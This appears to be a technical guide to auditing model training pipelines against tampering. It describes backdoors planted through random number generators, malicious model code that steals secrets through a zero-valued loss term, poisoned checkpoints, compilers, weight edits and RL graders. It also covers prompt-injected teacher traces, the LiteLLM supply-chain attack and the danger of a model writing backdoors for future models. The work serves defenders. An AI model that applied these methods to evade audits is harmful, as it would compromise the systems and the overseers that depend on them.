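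Their defense, RNGGuard, first analyzes a framework's code to find every function that depends on random numbers. When training starts, it replaces insecure functions with safer ones. It can also sample 100 numbers at a time during the run and test whether they have the expected distribution. When the researchers altered the function that sets a model's starting weights so that it drew from the wrong distribution, RNGGuard detected the change. On a small image model, one pass through the data took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds with the replacements and 132 seconds with the statistical tests.

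This case was easy to detect because the numbers were visibly from the wrong distribution. An attacker who selects among sequences that all look random could pass the same test. Long runs also produce false alarms. RNGGuard warns when a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so an uncompromised generator tested 10,000 times would trigger about 100 warnings. RNGGuard also has to load before the libraries it protects, which leaves it exposed to any malicious code that starts earlier, as the files in the compromised LiteLLM release did.

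### Model code that comes with the weights

Many published models come with their own code, which users must run to load or fine-tune them. Li and colleagues, whose attack used such code to steal secrets during fine-tuning, found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on the Hugging Face platform require it. They also cite a study that counted more than 45,000 repositories with model code that runs automatically on five platforms, none of which isolates that code from the rest of the user's system.

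The attack leaves the company's data unchanged and keeps the training log looking normal. The log records the value of the loss, while the gradient of the loss changes the model. The malicious code adds a term to the loss whose value is always zero but whose gradient is not, so the model learns the secrets without directly affecting the recorded loss. Four code-scanning tools raised no alerts. The researchers also asked two AI models to audit the code, one 20 times and the other 10, and neither identified the theft. Both described the code as unusual engineering or data maintenance.

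The attack had a weakness that a defender could use, because it mainly changed the model's later layers and needed many of them. In one test, it recovered 99.75% of the secrets when it could alter the last 14 layers, but only 14% with the last eight and 0.25% with the last four. An attacker would therefore find it hard to hide the attack by confining it to a few layers. Li and colleagues suggest recording the size of the updates to each layer and examining the chain of operations behind each gradient. They also think someone might find the attack by tracing the data through the code by hand. They did not test any of these checks.

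Larger models may be easier to exploit. When the share of secrets in the data rose to 0.68% of tokens, the attack recovered 67% of them from a 3-billion-parameter model and 85% from an 8-billion-parameter one. The most direct protection is to refuse the publisher's code and load the weights with an independently obtained implementation, where one exists.

### Starting checkpoints

Even with trustworthy code, the downloaded weights may already contain a backdoor. A saved copy of a model's weights is called a checkpoint, and most developers start from somebody else's. The earlier formula then needs another input:

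$$M = f(D, C, E, r, \theta_0), \qquad \theta_0 = f(D', C', E', r')$$

The supplier produced the checkpoint $\theta_0$ using its own data, code, environment and random numbers. An auditor who examines the fine-tuning data $D$ learns nothing about these.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) warns that poisoned checkpoints, like poisoned datasets, are a practical threat to coding agents because they can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

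*Malice in Agentland* measured how long such a backdoor lasts. The researchers took models that leaked users' information when a trigger appeared and fine-tuned them on clean data. In simulated customer service, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. For a web browsing test, the clean data came from the same collection they had originally poisoned, with every malicious example removed, and the backdoor still worked 100% of the time. Performance on ordinary tasks improved at first, so a developer would have had reason to think the fine-tuning was going well.

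These backdoors were strong because between a quarter and a half of the examples that created them were poisoned. A weaker backdoor might fade sooner. But safety training isn't a reliable remedy either. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

As with data, a matching hash doesn't show that the original file was clean. Better evidence would be a signed record of the data and code used to produce the checkpoint, along with tests of the checkpoint before fine-tuning. Attacks are hard to detect automatically. *Malice in Agentland* tried a method that compares a model's internal activity with a baseline from clean data. The method flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless customer service tasks and all harmless web tasks, because the baseline data did not match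 the tasks closely enough.

### Changes after training

The attack in *ImpNet* happens after training. A compiler translates a trained model into instructions for a particular kind of chip. Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used machine-learning compiler, so that it added a small trigger detector to the compiled model. When the detector found the trigger, the model returned the attacker's output. The attack worked 100% of the time on image and text models and had no effect on other inputs.

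Ordinary testing would be very unlikely to set it off. The text trigger was a particular pattern of spacing between repeated words. Seven gaps of up to nine tokens each allow $9^7$ patterns, or about 4.8 million, and the researchers' pattern did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The image trigger used tiny color changes in a 10-by-10-pixel patch. With three color values per pixel, it had $2^{300}$ possible patterns.

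The dataset, training code and trained weights were clean, so an auditor could examine all three, or repeat the training run and get exactly the same weights, and still not find the backdoor. The evidence is in the compiler and the compiled file. In one infected language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. Clifford and colleagues think someone who already knows the attack could find it there, but that finding it is impractical in general. Automated scanners that look for programming errors wouldn't find it in the compiler's source either, because the code does exactly what its author intended. Someone would have to read the source line by line and then confirm that the compiler in use was built from it. The researchers advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they cannot verify.

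A developer can get some evidence of whether the compiler has tampered with a model, without reading the compiler's code, by running the uncompiled model alongside the compiled one. If the compiler has added a backdoor, the two should agree on clean inputs and disagree on inputs that contain the trigger. This roughly doubles the computation for each input checked, and it misses triggers in inputs that aren't checked.

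Developers often compile the training computation to make it faster, so compilers matter during training too, even though the map leaves them out. A malicious compiler could produce a program that computes something different from what the source code specifies, and a reviewer who read only the source would find nothing wrong. *ImpNet* did not test this attack.

Someone can also edit the finished weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to give a capable agent a backdoor. The technique, Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could identify the unusual edits. A simpler check is to hash the weights when training ends and compare the result with the deployed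 file's hash.

The hashes won't match if the developer has compressed the model in between. Quantization, a common form of compression, stores each weight with less precision to save memory. Clifford and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which the backdoor stayed dormant in the full-precision model and became active only after quantization. An auditor should therefore test the version that people will use, and the developer should record how it was made from the original.

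### Data that reinforcement learning creates

All the points so far assume that a fixed dataset exists before training. In reinforcement learning, much of the data doesn't exist until the run is under way. The developer stores a set of tasks, and the model attempts each one in an environment, such as a website or a computer with code to repair. A grader scores each attempt, and the training code then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An auditor who checked the tasks beforehand could not have seen these attempts.

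The stored part can be very small. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, used only 100 to 200 different tasks in its reinforcement learning stage. An auditor could read every task without learning what the environment returned to the model or how the grader scored the attempts.

The grader matters because its scores determine what the model learns. One common method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores:

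$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If an attacker altered the grader to give extra points for a certain behavior, the model would learn that behavior even though the list of tasks had not changed.

Training with an uncompromised grader can also leave an existing backdoor in place. *Malice in Agentland* used this method to train a backdoored model on 200 clean tasks, with a grader that checked only task completion. After three passes, the model's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so training never penalized the model for responding to it. Even if it had appeared, an attempt that completed the task and leaked a customer's details would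 have earned the same score as one that only completed the task.

The same researchers tested a compromised environment. They had a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks and recorded its sessions, or traces, as training data for a smaller "student". The attacker could not edit the recordings but controlled a tool or web page that the teacher used, and hid instructions in it to send private information to an outside server. The teacher sometimes followed these instructions, and the sessions in which it did so became part of the student's training data.

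In the customer service test, 200 of 4,000 examples were poisoned in this way. The student followed the hidden instructions 17% of the time before training and 100% of the time after. In the web test, 1,242 of about 54,000 examples were poisoned, and the rate rose from 41% to 92%. The compromised data also raised the student's success rate on customer service tasks from 23% to 44%.

The student learned through supervised fine-tuning on recorded sessions, not reinforcement learning during a live run. The recordings existed before its training began and contained the hidden instructions as text, so a dataset auditor could have read them.

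Automatic screening would not have been enough, though. The researchers tried four models designed to flag harmful content. On the web data, the best one caught 69% of the poisoned examples and flagged no clean ones, but about 380 poisoned examples would have remained. Those could well have been dangerous, because in a separate experiment with direct poisoning, 225 examples were the fewest that had any effect and 454 were enough for a 99% success rate. On the customer service data, the model with the highest detection rate caught only 21% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged half of the clean ones.

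Developers can make live reinforcement learning auditable in the same way by keeping the attempts. The record should include everything the environment returned, every score, and the exact versions of the environment and the grader. An auditor can then rescore a sample of attempts with a separately obtained copy of the grader, or repeat the recorded actions in a clean copy of the environment and compare the results with the record. Repeating the actions is feasible for a simulated shop, but much harder for a live website that has changed since the run.

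The table lists what each kind of change leaves in the stored dataset and what an auditor would need in order to find it.

| Insertion point | Trace in the stored data | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation routine | None, unless the pipeline saves augmented examples | Library code, plus a log of examples, labels and random settings after augmentation |
| Batch order | None | Log of the examples in each batch, compared with the order that a seed fixed in advance would produce |
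| Random number generator | None | Verified generator code and a record of seeds; statistical tests for crude changes |
| Model code supplied with weights | None | Manual tracing of data through the code, update sizes for each layer, and the operations behind each gradient |
| Starting checkpoint | None in the fine-tuning data | Signed record of the supplier's data and code, and tests before fine-tuning |
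| Compiler used in training | None | Verified compiler, and a partial rerun with an independent one |
| Weights edited or compressed after training | None | Hashes before and after each step, a record of any compression, and tests of the deployed version |
| Compiler used for deployment | None | Verified compiler, and comparison with the uncompiled model on live inputs |
| Reinforcement learning environment | None in the task list; visible in the attempts if the developer keeps them | Saved attempts, and a rerun of recorded actions in a clean copy |
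| Reinforcement learning grader | None in the task list; scores survive if the developer keeps them | Grader code, and rescoring with an independent copy |

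## Auditing the training code

Much of the pipeline is readable code, and anyone who opened the right file would see the altered loss function in the film-review experiment. In a code audit, the auditor identifies the exact version that ran, lists the files that can affect what the model learns, reviews every change since the last trusted version, confirms that a second person approved each change, and then tests what the code does. The order of these steps matters because reviewing the wrong version provides no evidence about the model.

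### Fixing the version that ran

The repository may not match the code on the training machines. An engineer may start a run with edits that nobody has saved to the repository, a setting typed at launch may override the one in the file, and a job that restarts after a crash may pick up newer code. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 400 program failures on a Microsoft platform, in which 35% came from differences between the developer's environment and the platform's. The paper's own system, which Amazon uses to check language model training, confirms that a job runs the intended version of the framework with the library versions it declares, and allows no differences.

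Git, the usual tool for tracking code, identifies each saved version by a hash that covers its contents. At every start and restart, the launch script should record that hash, store the full settings, and stop if any file differs from the saved version. If the developer kept no such record, the auditor can review only the version that the developer believes ran.

Some of the code may also be outside the reviewed repository. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, staff review changes to the company's shared codebases, which hold most of the nontrivial code for model development but only some of the research code.

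### Listing the files that matter

The auditor starts from the command that launched the run and follows every file it loads. Searching only for files with "loss" in the name can miss the code that computes the loss. Of the three popular libraries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined, two computed the loss in separate modules, but the third, transformers, computed it inside each model's code. In Hugging Face's documentation for transformers, *Trainer features* also describes an argument that replaces the default loss function. One line in a launch script can therefore change the loss without any change to the file that normally computes it.

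The list of code to audit also includes hooks, which are functions that PyTorch, a widely used framework, runs whenever data passes through a chosen layer. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) used hooks to plant faults in models without rewriting each model's code, and an attacker could do the same. In reinforcement learning, the written instructions for a grader model also count as code, because changing them changes the reward.

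The table gives examples for each part of the list. All except the reward fault come from Wen and colleagues, who found 61 problems in two months of testing five recent models on three training frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning the run continued with no error and a falling loss.

| Part of the code | What to include | A fault that raised no error |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Loading, tokenization, shuffling, augmentation, and the mask that selects which tokens count toward the loss | The mask left out the token that ends a reply, so the model did not learn to stop |
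| Loss and gradients | Loss functions, the model's own code, hooks, and averaging across machines | Some weights received eight times their proper gradient when eight processors shared the work |
| Reward | Graders, their instructions, environments, and the code that assembles what a grader sees | Graders could see reasoning that they were not supposed to score |
| Updates | The optimizer (the code that changes the parameters), its settings, and numerical precision | 92% of sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values |
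| Saving and loading | Checkpoints, restarts, and conversion between file formats | A loader swapped rows and columns in some weights, so training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48 |

### Reviewing the changes

The auditor next compares the version that ran with the last one that somebody examined thoroughly. Comparing the files directly is more reliable than using the developer's record of approved changes, since an attacker may have edited a file without approval. If no trusted version exists, the first audit has to cover every file in the version that ran.

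The reviewer compares each change's stated purpose with its effect. A change described as "faster logging" should not edit labels. The reviewer also looks for code that alters examples after the loader has finished, runs the model more than once per batch, computes gradients outside the normal update, or behaves differently depending on the step number or the current loss. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's sample listing, the attack adds about nine lines to a four-line training loop, and the added lines show nearly all of these warning signs. A real attacker would probably spread them across helper functions with ordinary names.

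The reviewer also needs a written description of the intended loss, reward and update rule, because a malicious change can look reasonable in the code alone. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of mismatches between scientific papers and their code, includes planted mismatches of this kind. Its instructions for planting them rule out bugs that someone could recognize from the code alone, so the changed code is reasonable in itself but does something different from what the paper describes.

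### Requiring a second approver

Someone other than the author should approve each change. The approval should apply to one exact version, so that any later edit cancels it, and the launch system should run only approved versions. Otherwise a person with access to the training machines can skip the review.

A case at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, shows the kind of insider risk this rule addresses. In October 2024, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Chinese media had reported that the intern put code into a shared model, making colleagues' results erratic, and that the incident involved more than 8,000 processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the reports exaggerated and said its commercial projects were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million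 yuan, about $1.1 million.

ByteDance confirmed the dismissal and its stated reason, but the description of the method comes from media reports. Neither a dismissal nor a lawsuit is a court finding that the intern did it. The intern is accused of sabotaging colleagues' work, not of inserting a backdoor.

Many developers now also have AI models review code. At the time of its report, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to check proposed changes for common errors, obvious security holes and differences between what a change was meant to do and what it did. One risk Anthropic assesses in the same report is that a model might write backdoors into code to help future models. If a model wrote a change, another copy of that model isn't a very independent reviewer, so the second approver should be a person or a different model.

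### How much reviewers find by reading

Recent evidence gives little reason to rely only on reading the code. In tests by Wen and colleagues, an AI agent read the framework code while preparing the other checks. It found four of the 61 problems before any check did, including two of the 32 silent ones. The agent was setting up tests, not doing a full review, so this isn't a true detection rate. But the two AI models that audited Li and colleagues' secret-stealing code never identified the theft.

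Reading the code works much better when the reviewer knows where to look. Once Wen and colleagues had a symptom, they traced 50 of the 61 problems to the responsible code. Reading the code also caught the swapped weights in the table, even though that run had passed a test for stable training.

Very small changes in code can have real effects. Gwardys found that GCViT, an image model in the popular library timm, gave different predictions for a picture depending on which other pictures were in the batch. The code called "repeat" where it needed "repeat_interleave". Both functions copy data but order the copies differently. A reviewer could easily miss the error, and it didn't show in the loss or the accuracy.

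These studies tested AI reviewers and automated tools on various kinds of faults, but they don't measure how often an experienced person would find a deliberately hidden change. I would guess that human reviewers would fall well short of finding every such change, because they face the same plausible-looking lines.

### What ordinary tests check

When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov published their attack in 2021, the tests for all three libraries checked the shape of the loss, such as whether it was a single number, but not its value. The attack changes the loss's value but not its shape, so it would have passed these tests.

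This is no longer true everywhere. VeOmni, a current training library, has a test that compares the loss and the size of the gradient, with a default tolerance of 0.01. According to Wen and colleagues, the tests for Megatron-LM, a framework for large models, compare short runs with reference runs. But coverage is still uneven. In April 2025, a contributor to verl, a reinforcement learning library, requested tests to check that the loss is equal under different settings (*Tests for gradient accumulation*, 2025). A public listing still shows the request as open.

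Gradient accumulation handles a batch that doesn't fit in memory. The code splits the batch into groups and adds up their gradients, which should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. But in October 2024, Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, reported that with the total batch size fixed at 16, splitting the batch into more groups always gave a higher training loss.

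Averaging losses incorrectly can produce this kind of error. Suppose one group has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3.0. The correct average over all 110 tokens is 1.18, but averaging the two group averages gives 2.0. Both results are single numbers, so a shape test passes either way.

Even a test of values can miss an attack if it compares the code with itself. If someone altered the loss before the developer recorded the reference run, the reference contains the attack too. Wen and colleagues therefore require a reference that the code under test did not produce.

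Other common tests check only whether training works at all. To evaluate a set of 18 checks, Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent fault in 191 models that weren't used to develop them. The checks caught 78% of the faults. A "smoke test", which runs one training step and checks that the loss is finite, caught essentially none. Checking that a model can memorize a single batch caught 22%, and a monitor that watched training for symptoms caught 48%. These weaker tests failed largely because the loss still fell with many of the faults, as it does with a backdoor. None of the planted faults was a backdoor, so the 78% figure doesn't carry over to attacks.

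Watching the loss during the real run has the same problem. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding errors in training spread over many processors, warns that a faulty program can produce loss and gradient curves similar to those of a correct one.

### A loss test worked by hand

A better test uses a model so small that the auditor can calculate the right answer independently. Suppose a spam filter counts how often the word "prize" appears in an email, calls that number $x$, and computes

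$$P(\text{spam}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wx + b)}}$$

with the parameters fixed at $w = 2$ and $b = -1$. The test batch has four emails.

| Email | Label | $x$ | Probability of the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your invoice for March is attached" | Legitimate | 0 | 0.7311 | 0.3133 |
| "Claim your prize" | Spam | 1 | 0.7311 | 0.3133 |
| "Prize draw: collect your prize" | Spam | 2 | 0.9526 | 0.0486 |
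| "The school prize list is attached" | Legitimate | 1 | 0.2689 | 1.3133 |

The average loss is 0.4971. The auditor puts this model and batch through the real training code and compares the result.

Now suppose the loss code secretly copies each email, adds "blue heron ledger" and labels the copy "legitimate". The phrase doesn't change this tiny model's predictions, but the copies of the two spam emails have the wrong label. The average loss on the copies is 1.4971. If the code averages this with the loss on the original emails, it returns 0.9971, about twice the correct value.

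The test needs a tight tolerance. If the code gives the backdoor a weight of $\alpha$, it returns $0.4971 + \alpha$, so a test that allows a 1% error would miss a weight of up to about 0.5%. A calculation this small has almost no rounding error, so the auditor can require agreement to six decimal places.

The auditor should also check the gradient, because testing only the loss would miss Li and colleagues' zero-valued term. In this example, the correct gradient is 0.0918 for $w$ and 0.1709 for $b$.

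A toy model can't reveal malicious code inside the real model, which needs a test of its own. Wen and colleagues take the first layers of the real model, train them for one step on fixed data, and compare the gradient $g$ with the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ from a separate implementation:

$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

Large models produce slightly different numbers each time they run, so the researchers first measure how much $s$ varies between identical runs and how much it changes with numerical precision. A run fails the test if $s$ is more than four times the larger of these two amounts. In the cases they examined, runs with no known defect reached at most 3.44 times that amount, and defects that caused a failure reached at least 4.35 times. The margin is narrow, and the second figure excludes any defect too small to cause a failure.

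The separate implementation usually comes from the model's publisher. That works for detecting accidental faults in a framework, but in Li and colleagues' scenario the publisher's code is malicious, so both gradients would contain the attack. An auditor who distrusts the publisher needs an implementation from someone else.

### Malicious code that waits

Both tests can miss code that runs only late in training. In one ImageNet experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack stayed inactive until the loss fell below 2. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to 1,000 categories has a loss of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, so a test on a new model would not have triggered the attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also describe a version that averages the last 100 loss values and activates when the curve flattens. A test with a single batch would not trigger that version because it produces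 only one loss value.

To make it harder for an attack to evade the tests by waiting, the auditor can run them from checkpoints saved late in training, with the real settings and for several hundred steps. The number of steps matters because an attack may alter only some batches. If it alters 10% of them at random, the auditor has to check 29 batches for a 95% chance of including at least one altered batch. If it alters 1%, the auditor has to check 299.

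However, malicious code can detect a test from other cues, such as the number of machines or the presence of a testing program. A passing test shows only that the code computed the right loss under the test's conditions. To check what the code did in the real run, auditors need to repeat parts of that run or monitor the computation as it happens.

### Comparing each step with a signed reference

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose monitoring the computational graph, which records the operations that connect the model's inputs and parameters to the loss. The framework follows the graph backward to compute the gradient. Their full attack runs the model a second time on the poisoned copies, which adds a second branch to the graph.

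An expert first builds the computational graph from reviewed code, checks the graph, and signs a saved copy. During training, a program compares each loss's graph with the signed copy and raises an alarm if the two differ at all. It has to do this at every iteration, because an attack can succeed by altering only some of them. Counting calls to the loss function would not be enough, since malicious code can compute a loss without calling it.

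The check assumes that the attacker can change only the code that computes the loss, not the optimizer or the training settings. An attacker who controls the optimizer could pass the check and then change the parameters directly. The check also assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the signed graph. The comparison program needs the same protection, and a malicious library in the same process could interfere with it.

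Inspecting PyTorch's computation graph would probably also miss attacks that replace examples instead of adding them. The graph records operations that affect the gradient, and may not show a word or label swapped before the model runs. The reduced film-review attack, which replaced half the reviews in some batches, could leave the graph unchanged if the code made the swap early enough. A log of the examples that enter the model would cover this case.

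Requiring an exact match is also harder with current models. Wen and colleagues note that newer layer types can use different code depending on the settings and text length. A developer would need a signed graph for each legitimate variant, or the check would produce false alarms.

### Why time and memory are weak signals

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's full attack slows training because it adds one forward pass (running the model) and two backward passes (computing gradients) to each batch it alters. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. A normal step would then take as long as 3 forward passes and an altered step as long as 8, so altering every batch would make training take more than two and a half times as long.

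An attacker can avoid most of that cost. In the ImageNet experiment, a threshold of 2 delayed the attack until roughly the last third of training. If the code also altered only one batch in ten, total training time would rise by

$$\frac{5}{3} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 5.6\%$$

Without a stable baseline, the developer can't tell a rise of that size from ordinary variation, and memory use has the same problem.

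Recording how long each step takes is more useful than recording only the total time, because the unaltered steps then provide a baseline. Steps that take over twice as long as neighboring steps, for no known reason, are worth investigating. Timing would not expose code that only replaces examples, because replacing them adds very little work.

### Testing the reward code

The graph check doesn't cover the reward in reinforcement learning. The grader's score usually enters the loss as a fixed number, so a compromised grader changes the number but not the graph. Reward code therefore needs its own tests. Two accidental faults show how long a mistake in that code can last.

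Both involved the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of misbehavior. If the reward depends on it, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good rather than reasoning that reveals what it is doing, so developers generally try to avoid showing the chain of thought to the grader.

Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected only tasks involving computer screens, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much this had changed the final model's reasoning.

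An earlier error of this kind affected the training of Opus 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that it exposed the chain of thought in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood speculates that many teams were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake.

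In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built an automatic scanner, ran it over its past training runs, and found that some of its graders had seen the chain of thought too. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which assesses OpenAI's account, puts the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 1.5% of training attempts. The scanner is a good example for auditors because it checked what the graders had actually received, including in runs that everyone had considered finished.

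A simple version of this check is to read a random sample of the exact inputs to the reward code. Redwood Research estimates that 100 samples would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error, provided the reader knew to look for it. If 8% of episodes are affected, 36 samples give a 95% chance of including at least one. The same chance requires 199 samples if 1.5% are affected, and about 30,000 if 0.01% are. Sampling separately from every environment is more efficient, since a fault in one environment's code may affect all of its episodes but only a small share of the total.

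An auditor who can run the code can get a clearer answer by putting a unique string into the chain of thought and searching the grader's input for it. The same method works for anything else the grader should not see.

Redwood Research also suggests changing the chain of thought, leaving the rest of the attempt alone, and checking whether the reward changes. The same method can expose a hidden dependence on any feature, including one an attacker has added, if the auditor thinks to vary it. But graders that are language models give slightly different scores each time, which can hide a small effect. OpenAI found no easily measured effect of the chain of thought on its graders' scores. Redwood Research replied that the measurements could not rule out a change in 1% of scores, and that even an effect too small to detect might matter over a training run of that size.

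## Auditing the software environment

A code audit covers the files that the developer wrote or approved. Those files rely on software from other people, including the Python interpreter, often hundreds of libraries, a container (a packaged copy of the operating system's files and programs), compilers, and graphics processor drivers. This software is the environment, $E$, in the earlier formula. Any part of it can change what reviewed code does, so an auditor has to find out what was on the training machines and what ran during training.

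### How reviewed code can run wrongly

Suppose one line of the training code calls a library's cross-entropy function, a standard loss for classification. Python looks up that name when the line runs, and by then any other code in the same process may have attached it to a different function. Testing and monitoring tools do this routinely. A malicious library could substitute the altered loss from the film-review experiment in the same way. The training repository, its hash and its approval records would not change.

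The switch can also happen outside Python. A container can include a setting that makes the operating system load a different copy of a library. A malicious compiler or driver can change the calculation without leaving a trace in the Python files. Clifford and colleagues showed this for deployed models with a compiler attack.

Reading the libraries' source code helps but isn't enough, because the machine runs a package that somebody built from source, and that package may contain something the source does not.

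### Thompson's argument about compilers

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made this point in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler written in the language it compiles, so each new version is built with the previous one.

Thompson first changed the compiler so that it added a secret password to the system's login program whenever it compiled that program. The login program's source stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the change. Thompson therefore added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He could then build the altered compiler once, install it, and delete both changes from the source. Anyone who later rebuilt the compiler from that clean source would have to use the installed compiler, and would get another compromised one.

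Reading source code, however carefully, can't establish that a program is clean, because the tools that build the program are also inputs. So is the system that builds and publishes a library. An attacker who controls that system can have it build from different source, without needing anything as clever as Thompson's compiler.

### A malicious release from the official pipeline

This happened to LiteLLM, the Python package mentioned earlier, which programs use to call more than 100 language model services through one interface. On October 21, 2026, a malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and in two public registries of container images.

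*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the maintainers' account of their investigation, traces the attack to a mistake in May, when a file containing a master key ended up in a public repository. The company removed the file but did not revoke the key. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter an internal tool for running AI agents and found an access token belonging to the owner of the company's account on GitHub, which hosts its code. With that token, the attacker ran jobs that extracted the tokens of two engineers.

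The project kept its release instructions in a separate repository with strict approval rules. The attacker tried to change those instructions through the normal process but couldn't get approval. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change. From then on, the release system fetched its source from a lookalike repository. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) identifies it as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm".

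Publishing a release normally also required approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, the maintainers had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The second-approver rule recommended for training code has the same weakness, because it requires two accounts and one attacker may control both. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule, so restoring it would not have been enough.

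The malicious version was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. It stayed on the container registry Docker Hub until 14:20, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the first incident reports. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. The number of infected machines is probably lower, because download counts include automated copies. But an automated job that installed the newest version every hour would have picked up the malicious one at least once.

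### Why the payload ran in every Python process

Most malicious packages can run only when someone installs them or a program imports them. The malicious LiteLLM package also ran in programs that did not import it, because of two features of Python's startup.

When Python starts, it reads the ".pth" files in the folder of installed packages. These files normally list extra places to look for code, but Python executes any line in them that begins with "import". Python also runs "sitecustomize.py" if one exists. The malicious release put a 12-byte .pth file in that folder that only imported the attacker's credential stealer. It also installed its own sitecustomize.py, which started a background process on Linux and macOS. Every hour, that process looked up a server address, ran the stealer again, and downloaded and ran whatever code the server supplied.

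Singh found that both files ran whenever any Python process started, even one that never imported LiteLLM. Martin reports that Microsoft reached the same conclusion. Microsoft's own analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), calls these files "startup hooks". Even pip, the usual tool for installing and removing packages, is a Python program, so a user who tried to repair the installation with pip would have run the malicious code again.

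A training audit that lists only the libraries the training code imports is incomplete. LiteLLM might not be on that list, but if it was installed in the same Python environment, the attacker's code ran before the first line of the training script.

### What the signature proved

When LiteLLM's maintainers announced the changes they made after the release, they confirmed that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" it. Microsoft's analysis supports the account of what the files did, but the evidence for who built and signed them comes mainly from the maintainers.

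Singh's comparison of the files fits that account. The published source package matched a genuine version of LiteLLM's code except for five edited files. Four of the edits also appeared in earlier, clean releases. The fifth added a line to the build settings that made the build tool copy in a folder containing the malicious files. The source package did not include that folder, so someone who read the whole package would have seen no sign of the attack except the extra line. The malicious files were in the built packages, which most users install.

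The signature was therefore valid, and it correctly identified the official pipeline. It didn't show that the pipeline had built the official code. How much a valid signature is worth as evidence depends on how attackers get in. Suppose that a share $s$ of malicious releases come from outside the pipeline and can't carry a valid signature, while all honest releases have one. The likelihood ratio is then

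$$\frac{P(\text{valid signature} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{valid signature} \mid \text{honest})} = 1 - s$$

If 80% of malicious releases came from outside the pipeline, a valid signature would cut the odds that a release is malicious to a fifth of what they were. But if an attacker controls the pipeline, a malicious release is as likely to have a valid signature as a legitimate one, so the signature gives no evidence of whether the release is safe.

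LiteLLM had already been attacked from outside in March 2026, when someone used an access token stolen through Trivy, a security scanner, to publish malicious versions directly to PyPI, according to Park. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the new release system that followed, which uses isolated environments and more checks. By October, the project was also signing its container images and had switched to a PyPI feature that accepts uploads from an approved pipeline without a stored password.

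*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), by the developers of a competing library at Mozilla.ai, argues for that last measure on the grounds that a compromised developer account can't be used to publish a malicious package if the pipeline is the only route to PyPI. The measure would have blocked an upload with a stolen PyPI token, like the one in March. But in October, the attacker used compromised developer accounts to operate the pipeline, so the argument holds only if those accounts can't change or start the pipeline.

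Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key. Instead, the signing service issues a short-lived certificate to the release job. An attacker can no longer steal a signing key and use it elsewhere, but an attacker who can run the official release job would still get a valid signature.

### The Lightning compromise

Lightning, also called PyTorch Lightning, is a framework that runs the training loop for the developer, including the calls that compute the loss and update the parameters.

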